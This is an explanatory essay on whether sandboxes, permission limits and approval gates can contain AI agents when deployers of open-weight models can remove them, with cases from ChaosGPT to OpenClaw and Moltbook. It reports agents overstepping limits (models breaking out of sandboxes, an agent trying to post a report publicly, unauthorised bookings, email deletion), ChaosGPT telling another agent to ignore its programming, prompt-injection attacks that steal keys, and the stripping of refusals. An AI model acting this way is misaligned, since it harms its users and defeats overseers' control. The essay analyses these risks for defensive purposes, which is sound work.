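# Safety controls on open-weight AI agents that work only if the deployer uses them

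## Open-weight agents, their controls and the claim in dispute

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web or send messages. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents as programming assistants, and anyone with the right hardware can build one around a model downloaded from the internet. Whoever runs an agent can restrict it by isolating it from the rest of the computer, giving it few permissions, and requiring a person's approval before it does anything risky. Some writers see these controls as a good reason to expect that agents will not escape human control in the next few years. The dispute is over whether that reasoning still holds when the person running the agent can leave the controls out.

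The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which might happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist shutdown. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says experts differ widely on how likely this is.

### How a model becomes an agent

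A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. Software called a scaffold, or harness, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, keeping a record of what has happened so far, and querying it repeatedly until the job is done. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the result this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and chooses its settings.

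In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains how the company's programming agent, Codex, works. In a harmless example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the software to newcomers.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. Besides the user's request, it contains a list of the available tools, the name of the current folder and a description of what the agent may do there. The model's reply is a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and a command for it. Here the command is `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
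2. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. With the README now in its prompt, the model can request the edit that inserts the diagram, and the scaffold carries that out in the same way. A longer job might take hundreds of such rounds.
3. The model produces an ordinary message in place of a tool call, reporting that it has added the diagram. The loop stops, and the scaffold waits for the user.

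The model can act on the computer only by producing requests, which other software either executes or doesn't. Sandboxes, permission limits and approval gates all operate between the request and its execution, so they are part of the scaffold and the machine and do not come with the model.

The model can also be replaced. Users can change the address to which Codex sends its prompts, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as working with any language model that answers through the same interface. A deployer can therefore put the same open-weight model inside a scaffold with careful controls or one with none.

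### What each control does to the task

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the one around Codex, where the operating system enforces the limits on the agent's commands and any programs they start. By default, the agent can write only inside the project folder and a few temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. The README job stays within these limits. If the agent tried to download a drawing package or change a file elsewhere on the disk, the sandbox would block it until someone allowed an exception.

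An outsider could plant a line in a project's README telling any agent that reads it to collect the owner's login keys and send them to a remote server. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox against it needs both file isolation and network isolation. File isolation keeps a hijacked agent away from sensitive files, but the agent could still leak whatever it can read if it has network access. Network isolation keeps it from sending anything out or fetching malware, but without file isolation it could tamper with system files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

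A control may not cover every tool an agent uses, though. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own command-running tool, and that tools the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

A permission limit sets which accounts and keys the agent has and what rights it has over which files. For the README, a deployer might let the agent submit changes to only one branch of the project. The agent would then propose the diagram, and a maintainer could reject it. The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does roughly this. It keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks where a change is going before attaching them. Read-only access would be stricter, since the agent could describe a diagram but not insert it.

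These controls are meant to limit damage in advance, whatever its cause. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that keys that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal, or an outside attacker.

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to allow an action. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual Codex settings for a project with version control allow the README edit without approval, but require approval for a command that needs the network or a change outside the folder. A stricter setting requires approval for every command that is not on a list of known safe ones. Gates are meant to catch actions that nobody foresaw when setting the boundaries, but their effectiveness depends on how carefully the person reviews each request.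 Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of the prompts they saw, and looked less carefully as the number of prompts grew. It responded by adding a sandbox and letting the agent run freely inside it, which cut the number of prompts by 84 percent.

Most scaffolds also offer an unattended mode that skips approval prompts. Auto-GPT, an agent program from 2023, called its version "continuous mode"; later tools use the name "YOLO". Other controls can stay in place when approvals are off. Anthropic, for example, publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that developers can skip approvals and rely on the container to limit what the agent can reach. But OpenAI's Codex also has a single option, `--yolo` for short, that removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation marks it as an elevated risk and recommends against it.

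### Hosted models and open-weight models

Where the model runs has not mattered so far, but it greatly affects who else can notice or intervene.

A hosted model is one that people can reach only through its provider's servers. The provider keeps the weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model behaves. On each pass through the loop, the scaffold sends the provider the whole conversation to date. In the README example, the provider's servers therefore receive the user's request, the file and the result of every command. The provider can log this traffic, refuse a request or close the account. (It may not keep a record. OpenAI, for example, has an arrangement under which it stores none of a customer's data.) If the provider stops answering, the agent stops too, even though the scaffold is still on the user's computer.

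An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. If the README agent uses one on a machine in the deployer's office, the deployer holds the weights, nobody else sees the traffic, and the way to stop the run is to end the program or cut the power. If the machine is rented, the cloud company can also switch it off, but it does not ordinarily read what passes between the scaffold and the model. The model's developer is not involved in either case.

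This worries people who defend computer networks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who works through ChatGPT, but that no such mechanism exists for a downloaded model. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that an attacker can run one locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, cautions in the same article that much of the AI-written malware researchers have found in circulation is not very good, and that few criminals yet have the skill to use these models at scale.

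Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Whoever holds the weights can also train out the refusals that the developer trained in. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same three researchers count thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Hundreds of those derive from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. The deployer of an open-weight model therefore controls both its refusals and external controls such as sandboxes and gates. Refusals affect what the model tends to do, whereas a sandbox limits what it is able to do.

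The same model can be both hosted and open-weight. The Chinese company Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. Z.ai can cut off a subscriber, but it can't control what someone does with a downloaded copy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though the best open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones.

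Running GLM-5.2 requires powerful hardware. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives its size as 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes. The model uses only about 40 billion of those parameters to produce each fragment of text, which reduces the computation needed, but all of them must be in fast memory for it to run at a reasonable speed. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory. The full model therefore needs two such servers, or one if the deployer compresses the weights to half their size, which somewhat reduces quality. Few people own such a server, but cloud companies rent them by the hour.

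The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is at the other end. Willison had it running on his laptop in late 2026. It takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or around 14 with heavy compression, so almost anyone with a good personal computer could deploy a model of this size.

### The claim and the objection

*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the clearest statement of the optimistic case. It argues that people have always delegated work to others who might have aims of their own, and have learned to manage the risk. In some ways, it argues, an agent is easier to manage than an employee. An employee does many jobs and needs access to many things, whereas a deployer can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, in its own sandbox, with exactly the information the task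 requires. Nobody has to watch it work, and if the result is bad, the deployer can delete that copy and try again.

Good results also go through checks before they take effect. Programmers already put changes through automatic tests, review by a colleague and a gradual, reversible rollout. Other professions have equivalents, such as the architect's blueprint and the ethics board that vets a clinical trial.

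The essay argues that competition will not necessarily force organisations to drop these checks, even though agents are more useful with fewer restrictions. It says that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work much faster with less oversight, but choose not to because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay does. A factory also takes months to build however quickly an agent draws the plans, so a week reviewing them adds little delay.

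The essay is mainly about a slow drift of power towards agents, and it grants that some organisations will supervise their agents badly. Its reasoning also applies to escape, where an agent keeps running against its deployer's wishes and the deployer can no longer stop it. The strongest form of the claim is that escape is implausible in the near term because several independent barriers would have to fail at once. On this view, agents run inside sandboxes, hold only the permissions their task requires, and need a person's approval for anything consequential. These controls do not rely on the agent's good intentions, so they should hold even against an agent that schemes.

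Some evidence supports the part of the claim about intentions. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's own defences, tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained instructions to read the employee's cloud-computing keys and post them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Neither the model nor the human user could be relied on to notice anything wrong, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

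One criticism is that the barriers are weaker than they look. A reader of the essay replied that a sandbox works only until an agent is capable enough to hack its way out, and that approval works only until an agent can persuade people to give it. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes broken out of a sandbox to finish a task. The claim is limited to the "near term" partly because this criticism becomes stronger as agents become more capable.

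The objection from open-weight models would hold even if every sandbox were perfect. Sandboxes, permission limits and approval gates protect only where deployers choose to use them, and some people who have open-weight agents do not. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, makes a similar argument about guardrails trained into the model, which it says offer "little to no defense" against dangers such as loss of control once a model is open.

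## Which controls depend on the deployer's choice

A control is deployer-dependent if the deployer can omit it or switch it off without anyone else's consent. How often such a control is missing, and for how long, depends on who installs it and who would notice its absence. A control that the deployer has to install will be missing if the deployer forgets it, whereas one that is on by default stays on until someone removes it. An outsider who notices the removal may be able to respond, for example by closing an account.

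The deployer may be a company rather than the person using the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Garner Health used administrator settings to give all 550 of its employees the same default approval mode. The company, as the deployer, chose the setting its employees start with.

### Hosted and self-hosted agents compared

The tables below include some new controls. A provider's classifiers are separate models that screen requests and replies for signs of misuse. A spending limit caps an agent's computing charges. A network filter blocks connections to addresses its owner has not approved.

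The first table is for a hosted model that serves a programming agent on the deployer's own computer.

| Control (hosted model) | Who installs it | Who can remove it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | The model's developer | The developer only, though a user can sometimes get round them | The provider, if it checks its logs |
| Provider's classifiers and logs | The provider | The provider | The provider |
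| Account bans | The provider | The provider, though a banned user may open a new account | The provider, if it recognises the user |
| Sandbox | The deployer, or the scaffold's maker by default | The deployer | Perhaps the provider |
| Approval gates | The deployer, or the scaffold's maker by default | The deployer | Perhaps the provider |
| Spending limits | The deployer, the provider or both | Each can lift its own | The provider, which sends the bill |
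| Network filters | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network |

The provider might notice a missing sandbox because scaffolds such as Codex describe the agent's limits in the prompts they send to the provider. Anthropic can count how many Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off. A provider might learn much less from a scaffold it didn't make.

The second table is for an open-weight model on hardware that the deployer owns.

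| Control (self-hosted model) | Who installs it | Who can remove it | Who would notice | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | The model's developer | The deployer | Nobody else | Now deployer-dependent |
| Classifiers and logs | The deployer, if anyone | The deployer | Nobody else | Now deployer-dependent |
| Account bans | Nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply | Gone |
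| Sandbox | The deployer, or the scaffold's maker by default | The deployer | Nobody else | Only who would notice |
| Approval gates | The deployer, or the scaffold's maker by default | The deployer | Nobody else | Only who would notice |
| Spending limits | The deployer | The deployer | Nobody else | The provider's limit is gone |
| Network filters | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network | Nothing |

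The claim that escape is implausible depends mostly on sandboxes and approval gates, which a deployer can leave out whether or not the model's weights are open. Someone who pays for Codex, for example, can run it with neither. Open weights remove the controls that would otherwise remain after a deployer makes that choice. If an agent runs without a sandbox on a hosted model, the model may still refuse a step, a classifier may flag it, and the provider can cut the agent off. A self-hosted agent has no second party to intervene in this way unless the deployer arranges one.

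The provider is an imperfect backstop, since it has to be monitoring the agent and recognise what it sees. But it can end a run that the deployer can no longer end, because the agent cannot continue without the provider's servers. None of the other controls in the first table can do quite the same.

If the deployer rents a machine, a weaker version of the account ban and the spending limit returns, because the cloud company can close the account and will notice an unpaid bill. Some proposals would have cloud companies also check what their customers run. An employer's network filter works the same way wherever the model is. But a hobbyist at home usually controls the network as well as the agent, so in that case the filter also depends on the deployer.

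Self-hosting can also be safer. A hosted agent's scaffold needs a constant connection to the provider, even if the sandbox keeps the agent's commands offline. A self-hosted agent can work on a computer with no network connection, which gives it far fewer ways to escape. Deployers can also buy or download substitutes for the controls a provider would have supplied. For example, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A deployer could use it to check each of the agent's requests. But the deployer decides whether to install it, writes the rules, and can delete it.

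### Refusals that travel with the weights

Trained refusals are harder to classify. The developer trains them into the model, so every unaltered copy has them, even if the deployer has never thought about safety. A deployer can forget to set up a sandbox, but a refusal is missing only if the developer never trained it in or someone later removed it. Refusals therefore look like the one control that might still work when the deployer is uncooperative.

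A deployer can remove an open-weight model's refusals with little effort. Özcan and colleagues write that retraining a model to drop its refusals takes little expertise or money, and that using one of the "uncensored" variants already on Hugging Face takes even less. Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* that people who can download an open-weight model can turn it into an agent that rarely refuses harmful tasks and keeps most of its abilities. CAISI likewise cautions in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that a user who self-hosts a model can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist hostile prompts.

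GLM-5.2 may not have had many safeguards to remove. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested the model on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. SaferAI put the model's abilities in these fields only a few months behind those of two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it.

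CAISI was slightly milder, calling the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software). It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, so it may still have blocked some. The two organisations may have used different questions. CAISI also found signs that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor lax as well.

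Neither result is much evidence about escape, however. SaferAI measured whether the model would carry out a harmful request from a person. A model that never refuses has shown no tendency to defy its deployer, and it might be the quickest to stop when told to. A refusal would prevent escape only if the model refused to take a step in its own plan, such as copying itself to another machine, when no person had asked for anything harmful. How often GLM-5.2 would do so is a separate question from how it answers requests about hacking.

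Refusals matter more directly for release, in which a person deliberately launches an agent meant to run or spread where no one can stop it. That person needs an agent that will help, and SaferAI's test suggests that GLM-5.2 might do so without modification.

Refusals in hosted models can be bypassed too. According to The Next Web, another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work for many different forbidden requests, when it examined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can patch the models on their own servers, and their users then get the patched version, whereas Z.ai cannot patch a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone has downloaded. Tamper-resistant training, which aims to make refusals hard to remove, would help only with copies released after it worked.

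Some people doubt that open models should have strict refusals at all. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and a defender needs a model that will discuss attacks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Their disagreement is mostly about deliberate attacks, but it suggests that developers of open models will keep facing pressure from respectable users to leave refusals weak.

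By the definition above, the refusals in an open-weight model are deployer-dependent. If the developer trained the model to refuse some requests, those refusals still protect people who use the official version unmodified.

### Four kinds of deployer

People leave controls off for different reasons, and the reason affects whether they would want to stop a runaway agent and whether anything could persuade them to be more careful.

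A careless deployer hasn't thought about controls. They install a scaffold, accept its default settings, and would be alarmed to find that they couldn't stop the agent. Warnings probably do little for someone who clicks past them. Nearly all the improvement has to come from safer defaults, because this deployer keeps whatever settings the scaffold's maker picked. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users who had never chosen a setting got the new one automatically.

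The hurried deployer knows what the controls are for but finds them too slow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two choices for a user who is tired of approving permission prompts. They can set up a sandbox, which is safe but needs more configuration for each new thing the agent has to do, or they can use the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which turns off every prompt. Many people use this option despite the warning in its name.

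This deployer also wants to be able to stop the agent, and may be sitting nearby, but the agent could do something irreversible before they notice. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. With every check off, the report would have been public before anyone knew the upload had failed.

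Hurried deployers change their behaviour when a control becomes easier and cheaper to use. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because frustration with prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions altogether. Anthropic also stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses. Anthropic says that teams using the check complete about 25 percent more code changes, although keen users may have adopted it sooner and already been more productive.

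Curious hobbyists leave the controls off on purpose to see what the agent will do, as people did in 2023 when they turned on Auto-GPT's continuous mode to watch it run. Most presumably want to be able to end the experiment, but they may not have checked that they can. If the agent has keys to a rented server, closing the program on a laptop may leave something running on the server. Safer defaults won't help much, since hobbyists override them deliberately. A specific warning might help, such as one that the agent can spend money on a stored card, because hobbyists don't want to cause harm. The largest open-weight models need rented servers that charge by the hour, which may discourage hobbyists from leaving them on, but a model that fits on a laptop costs almost nothing to run overnight.

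A deployer who intends harm may still want to be able to stop the agent. An extortion gang, for example, wants the agent to quietly attack the chosen victim and stop once the victim pays. An agent that attacked other targets would attract the police and earn the gang nothing. The gang therefore has reason to keep a way of stopping the agent, and might even test the agent in a sandbox first. A much smaller group would want an agent that nobody can stop, perhaps for political reasons or simply to cause destruction.

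Defaults and warnings have no effect on either group, and both can remove whatever the model's developer put in. Hardware prices and a lack of skill may slow them down, but otherwise only controls that someone else operates can constrain them.

The same person can deploy an agent in a hurry at work and out of curiosity at the weekend, and a malicious outsider can hijack a careless deployer's agent. But most of these deployers would accept a control that caused them little inconvenience, which is the basis for the main objection to worrying about deployer choice at all.

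### Whether most people keep the defaults

The objection is that scaffolds usually come with reasonable settings and most people never change them. If so, agents without controls would be rare, and the optimistic claim would hold for nearly all agents in use.

The best measurements come from a study of how people used Claude Code, a hosted tool, which Anthropic published early in 2026, when the tool still asked for approval of each action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted in The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users increasingly let the agent run without any manual approval. The researchers interpreted this as gradually growing trust, though they allowed that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences. They also concluded that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, which suggests some caution.

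Anthropic published more detailed figures in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. The other three-quarters did not, which partly supports the objection. Over a longer period, however, about 62 percent of users had either used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the program through which the agent runs text commands.

Users had also weakened the prompts without turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of those active on the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some Bash commands without approval. Anthropic says that 5 percent allowed any command, and that another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can do almost anything on the machine, including deleting files, opening network connections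 and starting other programs. The share of users with such standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The 62 percent figure includes both people who clicked a box once and people who never see a prompt. Also, a session with approvals bypassed may be running inside a locked-down container, as Anthropic recommends, which would probably make it safer than a session with prompts and no sandbox.

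A larger problem for the objection is that keeping the default did not mean having a working control. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, slightly more than the 93 percent Anthropic reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that the control failed. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39 percent of them. Users evidently objected when they had something worth reading, but had mostly stopped reading the individual commands.

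Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who had seen few prompts and about 5 percent among those who had seen 50 or more. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

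The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have paid less attention. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Still, data from real use also favored the automated check. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose different modes may do different work, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

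People rarely supervise an agent well by clicking "approve", but they tend to keep the scaffold's default settings. A well-designed default can therefore protect careless and hurried deployers better than their own attention would. However, the automated check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

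The risk of skipping a control also depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode, 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded, and Codex's automated review cut that to 5.83 percent. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09 percent succeeded, even with permission prompts bypassed and no additional safeguards. A deployer who skips controls is relying on the model's own resistance to manipulation, which evidently varies widely among hosted models. The published comparison included no open-weight models.

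These measurements may not hold for self-hosted agents. Anthropic can count bypassed sessions because they run through its product and servers. Nobody can do the same for people running downloaded models with scaffolds of their choice, so there is no comparable figure.

It isn't clear which way the difference would go. Someone who runs an open-weight model in Codex gets Codex's sandbox and defaults, but someone who writes a scaffold in an afternoon may have no sandbox or approval prompts at all. The automated check that did so well in Anthropic's experiment is a model that Anthropic runs, so a self-hosting deployer would have to find a substitute and supply the computing power to run it. People who can set up their own model may be better than average at setting up a container, but some of them choose open weights precisely because they don't want anyone restricting or watching what they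 do.

The objection is also about proportions, but the danger depends partly on absolute numbers. If 100,000 people ran capable self-hosted agents and 99 percent of them kept a working sandbox (both figures are invented), 1,000 agents would still run without one. The risk of accidents would be much lower, since 1,000 agents have far fewer chances to go wrong than 100,000, and each would also need the ability and the tendency to escape. But better habits among other users do not reduce the number of malicious deployers, who download a model in order to run it without controls.

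## Agents run without controls, from ChaosGPT to OpenClaw

People have been switching off the approval step since agents became popular in the spring of 2023. The best-known cases range from one user's experiment that April to an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. As far as anyone has reported, the people who started the agents could still stop them in every case. How reassuring that is depends on why they could, and in 2023 it was mostly because the agent could not do much.

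### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT is a free, open-source scaffold released that spring. The user gives the agent a name, a role and goals, which the scaffold turns into a prompt for a language model. The model replies under fixed headings. A reply that Futurism reproduced contains thoughts, reasoning, a three-step plan and a criticism of the plan. The model also names a command, such as a web search. The scaffold runs the command, saves what it needs in files that serve as the agent's memory, and prompts the model for the next step.

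By default, Auto-GPT waits for the user to authorise each command, but continuous mode removes that step. Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student who tried the program, quotes the project's warning in The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*. Auto-GPT's makers called the mode "potentially dangerous" because an agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They strongly recommended running Auto-GPT in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs away from the real one's files. But users could turn on continuous mode with a single command, and nothing forced them to set up a virtual machine first.

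O'Dell had already seen the agent take a minor action he hadn't authorised. When he asked it for a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two, it also made a booking using his email address. After reading the warning, he deleted everything he had downloaded.

In early April 2023, a user set up ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT. The user gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user then ran it in continuous mode and posted a video about 25 minutes long.

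ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It also started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. When that didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

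The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the rest of the plan. ChaosGPT's output stated that it needed more power before it could have such a bomb, that manipulating people was the best way to get power, and that it should do this legally. It therefore started using Twitter. When Vice reported on the experiment, its only effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

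The agent stalled because it could not turn its goals into steps that would achieve them. It could look up a bomb and write about one, but it had no plausible way to acquire one, and its plans kept returning to more searches and writing. A person approving each step would have had little reason to refuse any of them, so requiring approval would hardly have changed the outcome.

One safeguard had a visible effect. The second agent refused, presumably because of OpenAI's training, and kept refusing when ChaosGPT tried to persuade it. But this barely hindered ChaosGPT, because the model running the main loop accepted the goals and could do the same searches itself. ChaosGPT's failure is therefore good evidence that a language model of early 2023 made a weak agent. It is very poor evidence that uncontrolled agents are safe, since a more capable model with the same settings would have faced no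 more controls. It is also no evidence of rebellion, since the deployer typed in the destructive goals that ChaosGPT pursued.

ChaosGPT's scaffold was open source, but its model was hosted by OpenAI. People still sometimes cite it as an example of uncontrolled open-source AI, and Vice called the video a look at "the current state of open-source AI". The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which other programs send prompts to the company's models. The version is a little uncertain, because Futurism describes Auto-GPT as an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous, and O'Dell paid for access to GPT-4 when he used it.

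OpenAI could have ended the experiment at any time by cancelling the user's access key, and the user could have closed the program. If neither had, the agent would have stopped when the account ran out of money. ChaosGPT is thus a clear case of a deployer switching off approval on a hosted model. Nobody reported whether it ran in a virtual machine. It did no harm beyond the tweets.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

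Newer scaffolds use the same kind of loop but give the agent many more capabilities. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages. *OpenClaw, Moltbook, and ClawdLab* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a review of the early research, describes how OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through 15 or more messaging services, and keeps memory files between sessions. Users can add "skills", packages of instructions for particular jobs, from a public registry that held more than 5,700 of them by February 2026. By then, more than 179,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

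Hermes Agent is a scaffold similar to OpenClaw that anyone can download. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, it differs mainly in how it organises memory and in that it can write new skills automatically. Both scaffolds work with hosted models and with models on the user's own machine, so we can't tell from the scaffold alone whether a provider could have cut an agent off.

OpenClaw's default access goes well beyond the accounts an assistant needs to answer email and keep a calendar. On a personal computer, it can reach all the files, credentials and services on the machine, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos*. It can also act without a message from its owner. Every 30 minutes, a feature called the heartbeat prompts the agent to read a checklist and do whatever the checklist requires. The agent can edit both the checklist and the file of instructions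 that governs its own behaviour.

Some of the risk came from OpenClaw's default settings, not users' choices. SecurityScorecard, a company that monitors security risks, found more than 15,200 OpenClaw control panels that strangers could reach over the internet. Weidener and colleagues report that this happened because the program accepted connections from any address by default. Careless deployers would probably have kept that setting without knowing that it exposed them. A separate flaw let an attacker run commands on a user's machine after a single click. The skills added another risk. Wang and colleagues tested 131 threatening skills from the public registry and found that agents were vulnerable at several points in their work and that the effects built up over long sessions.

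Even an expert can have trouble with an agent like this. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a February 2026 Business Insider article about Meta's director of alignment, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The headline describes her "email-deletion nightmare" with OpenClaw and quotes her as saying, "I had to run to my Mac mini." She presumably ran to stop the agent, which was using that computer. She could still stop it, so the incident was well short of escape, but an agent can delete a lot of email before its owner reaches the computer.

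Organisations may also struggle to stop their agents. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) cites a Kiteworks survey in which 60 percent of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55 percent could not isolate their AI systems from the wider network. Kiteworks and Tenable both sell security products, and "quickly" is vague, but the survey still suggests that many deployers have never worked out how to stop an agent.

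### What the agents did on Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where people may read but only AI agents may post. He said that his OpenClaw agent had written all the code. Within 72 hours, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of about 88 each. The site set no limit on registrations, and one researcher showed that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of accounts.

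Weidener and colleagues found six studies of OpenClaw and Moltbook from Moltbook's first two weeks, all of them preprints or technical reports. Riegler and Gautam collected about 22,600 posts and comments from the first three days and counted 506 prompt-injection attacks. Cryptocurrency content made up 19.3 percent of the total. Manifestos against humanity attracted a lot of attention. Jiang and colleagues classed about 93 percent of the posts on technology as safe, but only about 40 percent of those on politics.

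The manifestos show little about what agents do without supervision, because an owner can tell an agent what to post. Eziz found no reliable sign of the four-hour rhythm that Moltbook's heartbeat should have produced. People may have been prompting many of the posts by hand, but technical faults could also explain the result, since Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. Eziz also found that most comments never got a reply, so the agents conversed less than the totals suggest. Some agents did push back when they replied to others. In a study of 39,026 posts, Manik and Wang found that posts urging others to act were especially likely to attract replies that appealed to rules or norms.

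The prompt injections are a bigger concern. An agent that reads Moltbook while holding its owner's login keys could lose them in the same way as the programming agent with a malicious line in its README, and the owner may not know that the agent needs to be stopped.

No study separated agents on hosted models from agents on open-weight ones, and access would have varied by owner. Nobody reported an agent that kept running after its owner tried to shut it down.

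### Six agents with unrestricted shells

Shapira and colleagues tested what OpenClaw agents do when their owners remove the restrictions and other people try to exploit them. They ran six agents for two weeks in early 2026. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic.

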